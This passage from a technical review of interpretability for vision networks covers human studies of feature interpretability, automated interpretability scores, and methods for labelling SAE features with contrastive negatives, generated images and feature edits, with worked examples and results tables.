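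They released the responses as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), so that others could develop automated measures. They estimated that testing all of Inception V1's roughly 7,000 features with people would cost about $25,000.

### An automated stand-in for participants

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had already proposed replacing human participants with computer simulations. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) used IMI to develop the Machine Interpretability Score, which estimates how easily a person could solve the two-photograph task for a given feature.

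The score relies on DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each of the two test photographs, the program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating reference images, then subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. It converts the difference between the two results into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-)) - (s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-))\big]\Big)$$

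Here $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the strongly and weakly activating test photographs, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the two sets of reference images. The function $s$ gives the average similarity, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The feature's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

In an invented example, the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating references and 0.30 to the others. The weakly activating photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45 to the same two groups. The number in square brackets is then 0.30 − (−0.10), or 0.40. The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.16, but multiplying by 0.16 cannot produce a probability above 0.66, and the reported scores reach 0.99. The program presumably divides by 0.16 instead, which would give a probability of 0.92 here.

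The score correlated closely with human accuracy, at 0.98 for averages over whole networks and 0.80 for individual features. Human accuracy for a single feature comes from only about 30 answers, and the researchers estimated that the resulting noise would limit even a perfect measure to a correlation of 0.82.

They also tested predictions about features that people had not yet judged. They selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring features in each of two networks and recruited 236 people to do the task. As predicted, participants did better on the high-scoring features than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring ones.

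The researchers then scored more than 70 million features in 835 networks and found that networks with higher classification accuracy tended to have less interpretable features. When the nine-network study used photographs as reference images, it found no such relationship, but it compared far fewer networks.

The automated score uses DreamSim's measure of overall visual similarity to predict which features people find easy. DreamSim has no access to the feature's identity and does not produce a label. This shows that high accuracy on the task does not require knowing which property matters, though it doesn't prove that people also rely on overall similarity.

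### Neurons against dictionary features

Earlier human experiments had tested individual neurons or channels, many of which are probably polysemantic. As researchers turned to dictionaries of features, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared the two to see whether people found the features easier to understand. The study had 481 participants, of whom 392 passed the quality checks.

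The study measured interpretability by visual coherence, meaning that people can recognise a common pattern in a feature's top-activating images and find it in a new image. Participants did the two-photograph task for either neurons or dictionary features. The study used 80 neurons each from ResNet50 and VGG16.

The researchers made a matching dictionary feature for each neuron. They took the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most and used non-negative matrix factorisation, an older alternative to SAEs, to describe the whole layer's activations on those photographs as sums of ten patterns. They chose the pattern that was most often the strongest as the dictionary feature. For a neuron that responds to cats and cars, this would probably select a pattern for one or the other.

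| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: standard task | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II: control for image category | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III: control for image category | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary features were significantly easier than neurons in all three experiments. In the second and third, accuracy for dictionary features was also higher in deeper layers, but the same trend for neurons was not significant after correction for multiple tests. However, each dictionary came from one neuron's top images, so the results may not apply to large dictionaries trained on a whole dataset. The selection procedure also favours the most common theme in those images, which may make the selected feature more coherent than a typical one.

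The control in the second and third experiments was meant to stop participants from choosing the correct photograph without understanding the feature. For example, if the weakly activating reference images all show monkeys, a participant can rule out a test photograph of a monkey and choose the other one. The researchers therefore looked for weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from closely related categories. After inspecting the trials, they concluded that this had only partly solved the problem.

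*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, measured how much people could gain from ruling images out. It replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each feature's activation range, which should reveal little about what the feature responds to. Participants were still correct 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer.

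The nine-network study had reported accuracies of about 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the transformer, so ResNet-50 appeared easier to interpret. But ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its new baseline, while the transformer was about 26 points above its own. A three-point difference in accuracy between networks is too small to trust when their baselines differ by more than six points.

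Visual coherence is also a limited test for ambiguous features. The 481-person study treats coherence as the same as a lack of ambiguity, but the top images of the feature for a white throat or black eyes are highly coherent. A participant who noticed only the eyes would do well whenever the correct test photograph also had both.

### Pointing to where a feature is active

In a newer task, participants look at one new photograph and click where they expect the feature to appear. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) uses this task to compare SAE features from the final layers of six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw an optimised image, nine top-activating photographs and heatmaps for those photographs. The results come from 228 participants, about 40 per network.

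The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph, made with a technique called RISE. It hides random parts of a photograph and measures how the activation changes, so the heatmap marks regions that affect the feature. If $p$ is the fraction of pixels with a lower value than the clicked pixel, and $p_\mu$ is the fraction with a value below the heatmap's average, the score is:

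$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a heatmap pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest-valued pixel scores 1. For example, if 70 percent of pixels are below average and the clicked pixel is higher than 90 percent of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.2/0.3), or about 0.83.

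The researchers call 0.5 chance performance, but completely random clicks would not always average 0.5. In this example they would average 0.40. The test is therefore slightly harsher for features with small active regions, so this bias can't explain why such features did well.

The table gives median scores as percentages. In the last column, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* compares the same clicks with heatmaps from a second technique, HSIC.

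| Network | Training | RISE | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Supervised | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 71.0 | 64.9 |

Supervised networks learn from images that people have labelled by category, while self-supervised ones learn from images alone. CLIP, SigLIP and the two DINO networks are foundation models, meaning people reuse them for many tasks. All four scored lower than ViT-B, the supervised network in the same size class.

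The gap depends heavily on the heatmap. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 is 6.4 points with RISE but only 1.4 with HSIC, and with HSIC both DINOv3 and CLIP score higher than ViT-S. The evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP are harder to interpret than ViT-B is therefore stronger than the evidence that this holds for foundation models in general.

One likely reason for the lower scores is that these networks' features tend to be active over larger, less focused areas. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* measured how concentrated each heatmap was:

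$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The list $x$ contains the heatmap's $n$ values. $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is their sum, and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a heatmap of 10,000 pixels, $H$ is about 0.91 if the activation is spread evenly over 100 pixels, and about 0.51 if it is spread over 2,500. The networks with more concentrated features had higher location scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

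DINOv3 fits this explanation. Its training encourages features that reflect local detail, and it scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2. However, the nine-network study found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual features in the two-photograph task. The size of the active region probably matters more when the task is to point to it.

Another possible reason is that some networks group objects in less human ways. Colin, Oliver and Serre compared the networks with people's choices of the odd one out among three images. Agreement on broad distinctions between kinds of object correlated with the location score at 0.84. Agreement on fine visual differences was high for every network and did not predict the score. Image classification accuracy did not predict it either.

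Six networks are too few for these correlations to show which property makes features easier to find. The researchers may also have favoured the supervised networks by choosing the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compares versions of the same network family with and without training to match human perception, which should make such causes easier to separate.

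Participants cannot succeed at the pointing task by ruling out a wrong photograph, but they might still do well by clicking on the main object. The study did not test anyone without reference images, so it could not measure this. Every participant also saw the optimised image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so the results cannot show which of them helped.

### From predicting to labelling

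*Capability ≠ Interpretability* is the only one of these studies that also collected written labels. Participants used the same reference material to write a short description of a feature, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers chose about 300 features per network and collected roughly three descriptions of each. Across the pointing and writing tasks, 377 people gave 13,400 usable responses.

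The researchers scored the labels in two ways. Agreement was the similarity in meaning between different people's labels for the same feature, and ranged from 0.433 for DINOv2 to 0.519 for ViT-B. Plausibility was the average CLIP similarity between a label and small crops from the feature's top-activating images. It ranged from 0.253 for SigLIP to 0.274 for ViT-S, compared with 0.19 for labels matched with images from other features.

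Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of either score. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68, although their descriptions of these features agreed least and their clicks were least accurate. The paper also shows individual features that people named confidently but inaccurately.

Networks with higher location scores generally had higher label scores, with correlations of 0.84 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. The researchers suggest that either task might be enough on its own. This could be reasonable for ranking networks, but a good location score doesn't guarantee a good label for a particular feature. People could locate some features in the paper that they couldn't name well, and they could name others that they couldn't locate.

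Neither label score can establish that a description is correct. People can agree on a wrong description, especially if the top-activating images all suggest it. The plausibility score has the same weaknesses as other CLIP scores based only on top-activating images, including insensitivity to detail. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" received the same score on whole images and differed by only 0.03 on crops.

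People can also predict correctly with the wrong label. For the invented tail-feather feature, the label "bird" was enough to choose correctly in nearly every random pair. Borowski and colleagues found 92 percent accuracy with photographs, but that doesn't show that participants could have written correct labels.

None of the studies selected features because their images supported two competing labels. Borowski and colleagues used random features and some chosen for being easy to interpret. Later studies mostly used random features or ones important for classification. The studies' average scores could therefore hide poor performance on the features that are hardest to label.

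Researchers could test visual summaries on ambiguous features that have two plausible labels, using only pairs of photographs for which the labels predict different choices. One group of participants would see only top-activating images, and another would also see an optimised image or an icon. Both groups would write a label, then choose the photograph they expect to activate the feature more. If the plausible labels were "bird" and "feathers", for example, one pair could show a feathered hat and a bird whose feathers are hidden. The feature's measured activations would then show whether the label was right.

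## Which images should an automated labeller be shown?

An automated labeller usually writes better labels when it sees more images and when some of them do not activate the feature. Inactive images can rule out a property that the top-activating images happen to share. In the example from Ferrando and colleagues, where the labeller mistook a branch feature for a bird feature, a photograph of a bird with no branch would have helped. It is less clear how to find such images, because photographs chosen for their resemblance to the top-activating ones improved labels in one study and made them worse in another.

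### How many images, and how strongly activating

Meissen and colleagues tested these choices on three datasets: computer-rendered faces, slides of tissue from head and neck cancers, and satellite images of Europe. They trained SAEs on whole-image embeddings, using DINOv3 for the faces and satellite images and UNI2, a specialised network, for the tissue slides. They gave GPT-4.1 positives and negatives for each feature and had it write a short label for what set the positives apart. They repeated the face experiments with Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model. They then used GPT-4.1 to evaluate all the labels in a detection test with up to 100 positives and 100 negatives per feature, where guessing would give an F1 of about 50 percent.

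More images helped on all three datasets. With GPT-4.1, going from one image of each kind to 24 raised F1 from 48.2 to 60.9 percent on faces, from 64.3 to 68.1 percent on slides and from 63.4 to 69.7 percent on satellite images. Most of the gain came early, and eight images were enough to reach 59.3 percent on faces, where labels written from a single pair were no better than guessing.

The best layout depended on the dataset. For faces, one grid of positives and another of negatives gave 59.9 percent, while sending every image separately gave 56.1. Separate images did better for slides (69.6 against 67.9) and satellite images (71.1 against 69.4). Meissen and colleagues suggest that aligned faces make small details easy to compare across a grid, whereas position means little on a slide. Alignment is at best a partial explanation, because putting each positive directly beside a negative should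 then also have worked well for faces, but it gave only 56.9 percent with GPT-4.1 and 50.1 with Qwen.

The researchers also varied how strongly the positives activated the feature. They ranked the images on which a feature was active and drew positives at random from those above a chosen percentile. The table shows F1 scores with GPT-4.1.

| Positives drawn from | Faces | Slides | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
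| Above the 10th percentile | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Above the 50th percentile | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Above the 80th percentile | 65.0 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Only the strongest | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

Using only the strongest images, the usual practice, scored about six percentage points lower than the best setting on slides and satellite images. Meissen and colleagues give two reasons. First, the strongest images in real data are often outliers. For example, a feature for pale-stained tissue may be most active on an empty slide, which is pale but shows no tissue. Second, the strongest images are less varied, so they share more properties unrelated to the feature. The rendered faces contain few outliers, which would explain why using images with high activations did less harm there.

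An earlier method takes the strongest images and keeps those most similar to one another. It scored 63.5 percent on slides and 64.5 percent on satellite images, no better than using the strongest images alone.

### Random, similar and synthetic negatives

Meissen and colleagues then compared ways of choosing negatives. Random negatives are any images with low activation. The other methods begin by changing the embedding $z$ of a positive image so that the feature's activation moves from $a(z)$ to a target $a^*$:

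$$z^* = z + \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,\big(a^* - a(z)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the feature's direction. The result represents an imaginary image identical to the original except for the feature. To find a nearest neighbour, the researchers set a low target and looked for the real image closest to $z^*$, comparing either embeddings or activations on all the features.

Each synthetic pair was made by moving the embedding to a high target and to a low one, then turning both results into pictures with a diffusion model. Icons are made in a similar way, but here the template changes from pair to pair and the labeller sees the feature both present and absent. The table gives F1 for each method, with GPT-4.1 as the labeller unless the heading names Qwen.

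| Negatives | Faces | Faces (Qwen) | Slides | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Neighbours by activations | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Neighbours by embedding | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Synthetic pairs | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random negatives were the safest choice. They came first in three of the four columns and second in the other, although their 0.6-point lead over no negatives on slides is too small to be reliable. Nearest neighbours did worse than random negatives in all four.

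Synthetic pairs scored higher only on faces with GPT-4.1, by 1.3 points. Meissen and colleagues calculate that a difference of 0.6 points is statistically significant on this dataset, but they assume five evaluation runs for each method. With one run each, the same formula gives a threshold of about 1.3 points, so this result is weak evidence unless the scores are averages over several runs.

The researchers attribute the results to the kind of concept involved. Many face features are local additions, such as glasses or a hat, which a generator can remove without changing the rest of the face. Slide and satellite features are often global. Removing "open water" from a satellite image means replacing most of the picture, and it is unclear what should take the water's place.

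This account is plausible, and for satellite images there is some evidence against the simpler explanation that the generator was less faithful. When the researchers passed the generated pictures back through DINOv3, the new embeddings matched the originals better for satellite images than for faces (average cosine similarity of 0.84 against 0.75), though the satellite pictures were less realistic by FID. But the type of concept cannot explain why Qwen did better with random negatives, because Qwen labelled the same face features. A smaller model may be worse at spotting a small difference within a pair, but the study did not test this.

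The two best methods for faces, random negatives and synthetic pairs, often succeeded on different features. Of 512 features, 116 had an F1 above 75 percent with both methods, 60 only with random negatives, and 54 only with synthetic pairs. Taking the better label for each feature would raise the average F1 to 72.1 percent. That figure is somewhat too high because the same test is used to choose the label and to score it. Still, it seems worthwhile to write a label with each method and test both on new images.

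### A check against known attributes

The face dataset comes with records of what each picture shows, so Meissen and colleagues could compare generated labels with correct ones. They trained a direction to detect each of 14 recorded attributes, such as a beard or closed eyes, and labelled these directions as if they were unknown features. The average F1 was 85.2 percent for labels from random negatives, 87.5 percent for labels from synthetic pairs, and 88.2 percent for the true names. The true names fell short of 100 percent because the directions did not detect their attributes perfectly.

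The averages are close, but some individual labels were wrong. With random negatives, the direction for red lipstick became "Dark/Black Lipstick", and the one for dark hair became "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". The paper's appendix explains how a wrong label can still score well. Suppose a direction detects its true attribute with an F1 of $\phi$, and the wrong label overlaps with that attribute to a degree $c$. If the errors are independent:

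$$F_1 \approx c\,\phi$$

If a direction detects dark hair with an F1 of 0.95 and its label overlaps with dark hair at 0.9, the score would be about 0.86. A correct label for a less accurate direction could get the same score.

### From discarded words to contrastive labels

The idea of showing a labeller negatives chosen to resemble the positives goes back at least to FALCON, a method from Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*. FALCON crops each top-activating image to the region that matters most for the feature, finds matching captions in a large collection, and ranks the words that the captions share. It then looks for images that resemble the top-activating ones in the rest of the embedding but have a below-average activation for the feature, and discards any word that describes them.

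One feature responded to komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. The highest-ranked words were "white" and "dog", but both also described the look-alikes, so FALCON discarded them and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". This rule can remove part of a correct label. If a feature responds only to white corded coats, for example, "white" belongs in the label even though other white dogs don't activate the feature. FALCON also requires more than ten strongly activating images, which only about 20 percent of features had. Kalibhat and colleagues turned to groups of features to explain more of the network.

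*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend et al., 2025) describes a method that works for any feature with top-activating images. SemanticLens averages the CLIP embeddings of about 30 of these images and selects the label whose text embedding is closest to the average. Averaging reduces the influence of details that vary between images, but it cannot remove a property that most of them share.

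Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, combined the two ideas. For each top-activating image $x^+$, they choose the image with the most similar CLIP embedding among those that activate the feature below its mean $\mu$:

$$x^- = \underset{x:\; a(x) < \mu}{\arg\max}\; \langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x) \rangle$$

In this formula $\phi$ is the CLIP embedding, scaled to length 1, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The pairs serve two purposes. To propose labels, a vision-language model sees nine top-activating images in one grid and their nine look-alikes in another. The prompt asks for three concepts that are present in every image of the first grid and absent from the second. To choose between proposed labels, the researchers subtract what the two images in each pair have in common:

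$$v(\gamma) = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much of the component along the look-alike's embedding to subtract, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The method sums the results for all pairs, weighting stronger activations more heavily, and selects the label whose embedding has the largest dot product with the sum.

### The carton and the cat

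Bouanani and colleagues illustrate the method with a neuron that responds to cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the neuron's top images show cats, and a labeller may name it "cat". A look-alike would be a photograph of a cat without a carton.

In this invented example, each embedding has only two numbers. The label "cat" is at (0, 1). The label "carton" is at (0.98, 0.20), which overlaps a little with "cat" because the two often appear together. A third label, "parcel", is at (1, 0) and has no overlap with "cat". A top-activating image of a cat in a carton is at (0.6, 0.8), and its look-alike, which shows only a cat, is at (0, 1).

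The dot product of the two images is 0.8. The subtraction therefore leaves (0.6, 0.8) when $\gamma$ is 0, (0.6, 0.4) when it is 0.5, and (0.6, 0) when it is 1. The labels score as follows:

| Label | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| carton | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| parcel | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Without subtraction, "cat" scores highest. Subtracting half of the shared part gives the correct answer. Subtracting all of it also removes the part of "carton" that overlaps with "cat", so "parcel" scores highest by a small margin.

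Bouanani and colleagues call this over-projection, and it also happened with real features. The look-alikes for an elephant feature showed other animals in similar surroundings. Full subtraction removed so much of what animals have in common that the resulting label was "elephant tree", a plant. A $\gamma$ of 0.5 gave "african elephant". For another feature, full subtraction corrected "spider" to "spider web", because the look-alikes showed spiders and insects but no webs.

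### How much the contrastive images helped

The researchers had six vision-language models propose labels for 200 SAE features. When the models also saw look-alikes, the 600 proposed labels included 529 different ones on average, compared with 390 when the models saw only top-activating images. This variety matters because, as McCann found, the same short label often ends up on many features. Adding look-alikes also made the labels better at predicting activations for all but one model, with an improvement of more than 18 percent for the largest model of the older generation.

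The label-selection test covered 200 units from each of two ResNets and two SAEs. Its main score was the average activation on images generated from the label, as a percentage of the feature's maximum activation in the dataset. When the candidate labels were a fixed list of class names, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 increased the score from 28.2 to 34.4 percent for ResNet-50. For one of the SAEs, the score rose from 50.4 percent to a peak of 58.4 percent at $\gamma = 0.9$, then fell to 57.2 percent.

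Subtracting the average look-alike embedding from the average top-image embedding gave only 28.4 percent for ResNet-50, so the advantage seems to come from removing the overlap separately in each pair. Adding generated labels to the candidate list also helped, but most of this gain did not depend on look-alikes. Across all the labelling methods, labels written from top images alone improved the score by 8 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for labels written with look-alikes.

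The gains were smaller on real images. In a simulation test, full subtraction raised the average correlation from 0.233 to 0.242. Linear Explanations, which uses no look-alikes but fits labels to activations across the whole dataset, reached 0.276. This result agrees with Meissen and colleagues' finding that moderate activations contain useful information, and suggests that look-alikes mainly improve the description of a feature's strongest responses.

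Bouanani and colleagues also labelled 64 features of a network for skin lesions. The top-activating images and look-alikes were so similar (average cosine 0.96) that full subtraction would leave only about 28 percent of an embedding's length. When GPT-5.2 wrote the candidate labels from both sets of images, the correlation was 0.216 at a $\gamma$ of 1 and 0.253 at 0.5. The best method without subtraction scored 0.229. Since the standard errors are about 0.02, the advantage of subtraction at a $\gamma$ of 0.5 is uncertain.

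Still, one example is convincing. Several methods labelled a feature "trichoscopic close-up", after the technique used to take the photographs. The look-alikes were taken with the same technique, so this label didn't distinguish them from the feature's images. Only the subtraction method produced the label "longitudinal nail streaks".

### Why similar photographs helped in one study and hurt in another

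Both studies used nearest neighbours as negatives but searched for them differently. Bouanani and colleagues considered only images whose activation was below the feature's mean. Meissen and colleagues lowered the activation in an imaginary embedding, then retrieved the closest real image. Their formula places no limit on that image's own activation, so a supposed negative could contain the feature.

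As an invented example, suppose the last of three numbers in an embedding is the feature's activation. A positive image is at (9, 0, 3), and setting the activation to zero gives (9, 0, 0). Photograph A is at (9, 1, 3) and photograph B is at (9, 4, 0). The cosine similarity to (9, 0, 0) is 0.94 for A and 0.91 for B, so the search returns A, even though A activates the feature as strongly as the original image. A labeller would then look for a difference between two images that both contain the feature. Bouanani and colleagues' rule would exclude A and choose B. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images differing only in the desired concept are rare, but they don't report how often their search returned images that activate the feature.

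The studies also used different baselines. Bouanani and colleagues compared look-alikes only with using no negatives, while Meissen and colleagues compared neighbours with both no negatives and random negatives. With Qwen, neighbours scored about six points higher than no negatives but about eight points lower than random negatives. The difference in baselines therefore explains only part of the apparent conflict, because GPT-4.1 did worse with neighbours than with no negatives on all three datasets.

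The scoring method probably matters as well, because look-alikes encourage specific labels, and generation tests penalise narrow labels less than detection tests do. But scoring can't be the whole explanation either, since look-alikes also improved the simulation scores of proposed labels on real photographs.

The most likely explanation is that similar photographs help when someone has checked that they barely activate the feature, and that unchecked ones can be worse than none. Gu and colleagues also gave their labeller low-activating images (see the next section). A researcher could test this by labelling the same features with no negatives, random negatives, and similar ones with and without an activation limit, then testing every label on both random and similar images.

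### Generating images to test each candidate

A labeller can also test its guesses on new images. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) had one model caption a neuron's top images and another summarise the captions as five candidate labels. They then generated ten pictures of each candidate and chose a label based on how strongly its pictures activated the neuron and how closely they resembled the top images. Generated pictures can separate properties that usually occur together in the dataset, but the method can only choose the correct label if it is among the five candidates.

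Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, turned this into a loop:

1. Measure the neuron's activation on photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes, and start a scoreboard with the five highest-scoring class names and five random ones.
2. Give the scoreboard to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ask for a new concept.
3. Generate five pictures of the concept and record the neuron's average activation on them.
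4. Add the concept and its score to the scoreboard, and repeat ten times.
5. Ask for one concept that summarises the best three, score it the same way, and return the highest-scoring concept overall.

The language model receives only words and scores, not images. For one neuron in a ResNet-50, the initial scoreboard included "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The model proposed "parallel bars" (0.35), "flat surface" (0.11) and then "weightlifting" (1.46). No later attempt scored higher, and the summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. The final label does not explain the high score for "pool table". Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the loop tends to pursue the most successful idea and may miss the other meanings of a polysemantic neuron.

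The comparison of LINE with other methods covered six networks, with 100 neurons from each. The AUROC comes from the benchmark *CoSy* (2024), which tests each label on pictures generated from that label, and the correlation comes from a simulation test on real photographs.

| Method | AUROC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, with a different image generator | 0.93 | 0.046 |
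| LINE, best starting label only | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect (20,000 common words) | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT (ImageNet class names) | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Bai and colleagues' method | 0.76 | 0.041 |

The AUROC favours LINE, because LINE selects labels by how strongly their generated pictures activate the neuron, and the benchmark used the same generator. In the third row, taking the best label from the starting scoreboard, without the loop, gives nearly the same correlation as the full method. The loop found a new best label for 25 percent of neurons, but on real photographs these labels barely improved the average. A software fault also lowered the scores of Bai and colleagues' method on two of the six networks.

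Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked some labels by editing photographs. When they removed a volcano from a picture, the activation of a "volcano" neuron fell almost to zero. The same happened when they removed a steam train and measured a "steam train" neuron. The editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or changed other parts of the picture, so a person still has to inspect the results.

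LINE's main advantage for an ambiguous feature is that it can test each interpretation separately, for example by generating pictures of branches without birds. This works only if the image generator leaves the birds out. The pictures can also fail to show the concept at all, as happened with "weighted axis", one of the less successful guesses for the weightlifting neuron. Generating pictures takes 88 percent of the computing time, and Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that good generators may not exist for specialised subjects such as medical and satellite images.

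## What does showing the effect of changing a feature add?

If two properties appear together in every photograph, a labeller cannot tell from more photographs which of them a feature represents. Changing that feature inside the network, while leaving the rest of the embedding alone, might reveal the answer. Researchers have shown labellers the result as an edited picture or as a language model's description, and both can improve on top-activating images alone. But when Gu and colleagues compared edited pictures with photographs that barely activate the feature, the photographs usually helped more, and they are easier to obtain.

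### Turning an edit into a picture

The method of Gu and colleagues, Reconstructive SAE Intervention, starts from a photograph on which the feature is active. It multiplies the feature's activation by a number $\gamma$ and changes the embedding of each selected patch to match:

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k$$

Here $h_p$ is the embedding of patch $p$, $z_{p,k}$ is the activation of feature $k$ on that patch, and $w_k$ is the feature's decoder direction. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, setting it to 1 changes nothing, and larger values strengthen the feature. As with icons, the SAE's reconstruction errors cancel out.

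In an invented example, a patch has the embedding (5, 2, 4), and the feature has an activation of 5 and the decoder direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Removing the feature subtracts (0, 3, 4) and gives (5, −1, 0), while doubling it gives (5, 5, 8). If the activation were 0, the embedding would remain (5, 2, 4) for every value of $\gamma$.

Scaling a feature has no effect where the feature is absent, whereas an icon adds the feature to a neutral template that may not contain it. Scaling shows the feature in a setting where it naturally occurs, and lets the labeller see what disappears when it is removed. But the photograph still contains everything that usually accompanies the feature, so the labeller has to look at the change and ignore the rest.

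The method edits only the patches where the feature is most active. It ranks them by activation and takes the smallest group that accounts for at least 80 percent of the total activation, with a minimum of four patches. If the activations were 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1, the first three patches would account for 85 percent, and the method would add the fourth to reach the minimum. This keeps the edit local, but the picture cannot show what the feature would do elsewhere.

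The edited embeddings then pass through the network's last layer and into the decoder of a representation autoencoder, a system that pairs an existing image network with a decoder trained to rebuild images from that network's patch embeddings. The decoder produces each picture directly, without the repeated noise removal of a diffusion model, so random starting noise cannot cause differences between the pictures.

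The rebuilt pictures are not exact. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the error with PSNR, a logarithmic score on which higher is better. The standard version, which uses only the network's final layer, scored 18.93, which means a typical pixel error of about 11 percent of the full brightness range. A version that sums 23 layers scored 27.03, or about 4 percent. Gu and colleagues used final-layer decoders. The 23-layer version would give sharper pictures, but most of its layers come before the edit and would still contain the original feature.

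Because of these errors, a labeller should not compare an edited reconstruction with the photograph. The decoder, rather than the edit, might have blurred a feather. It is safer to compare two reconstructions, one with the feature reduced and one with it increased, since both have passed through the same decoder.

This comparison separated the feature for a pattern's presence from the one for its density. Increasing the activation of the feature that seemed to concern pale tail feathers made the tail whiter. That makes a label about the tail's pose or flight less likely to be correct. It is weaker evidence against "prominent tail", because a whiter tail also stands out more.

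### How much the edited pictures helped

To see whether such pictures help in general, Gu and colleagues used the test described earlier, with pairs of look-alike photographs. They trained SAEs on two image networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, with four datasets: two of birds (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. For each of the eight combinations of network and dataset, they randomly selected 1,000 features that met their criteria and used five pairs per feature. GPT-5.6-Terra was again the judge.

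The evidence was either a set of pictures or a label that the same model had written from the top-activating images. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. "Edits" are the reconstructions with the feature reduced and increased, and "low" means the images with the lowest activation.

| Dataset and network | Label | Top images | Top + edits | Top + low | Top + low + edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
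| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

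On the bird and car datasets, adding edits to the top images raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while adding low-activating images raised it by 6.0 points. The edits still added 1.4 points when the judge already had low-activating images, so the two kinds of evidence overlap little.

With 5,000 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 0.6 points if the pairs are independent, so several of the individual gains could be due to chance. The gains are more convincing together, because edits improved accuracy in all six bird and car settings, with and without low-activating images.

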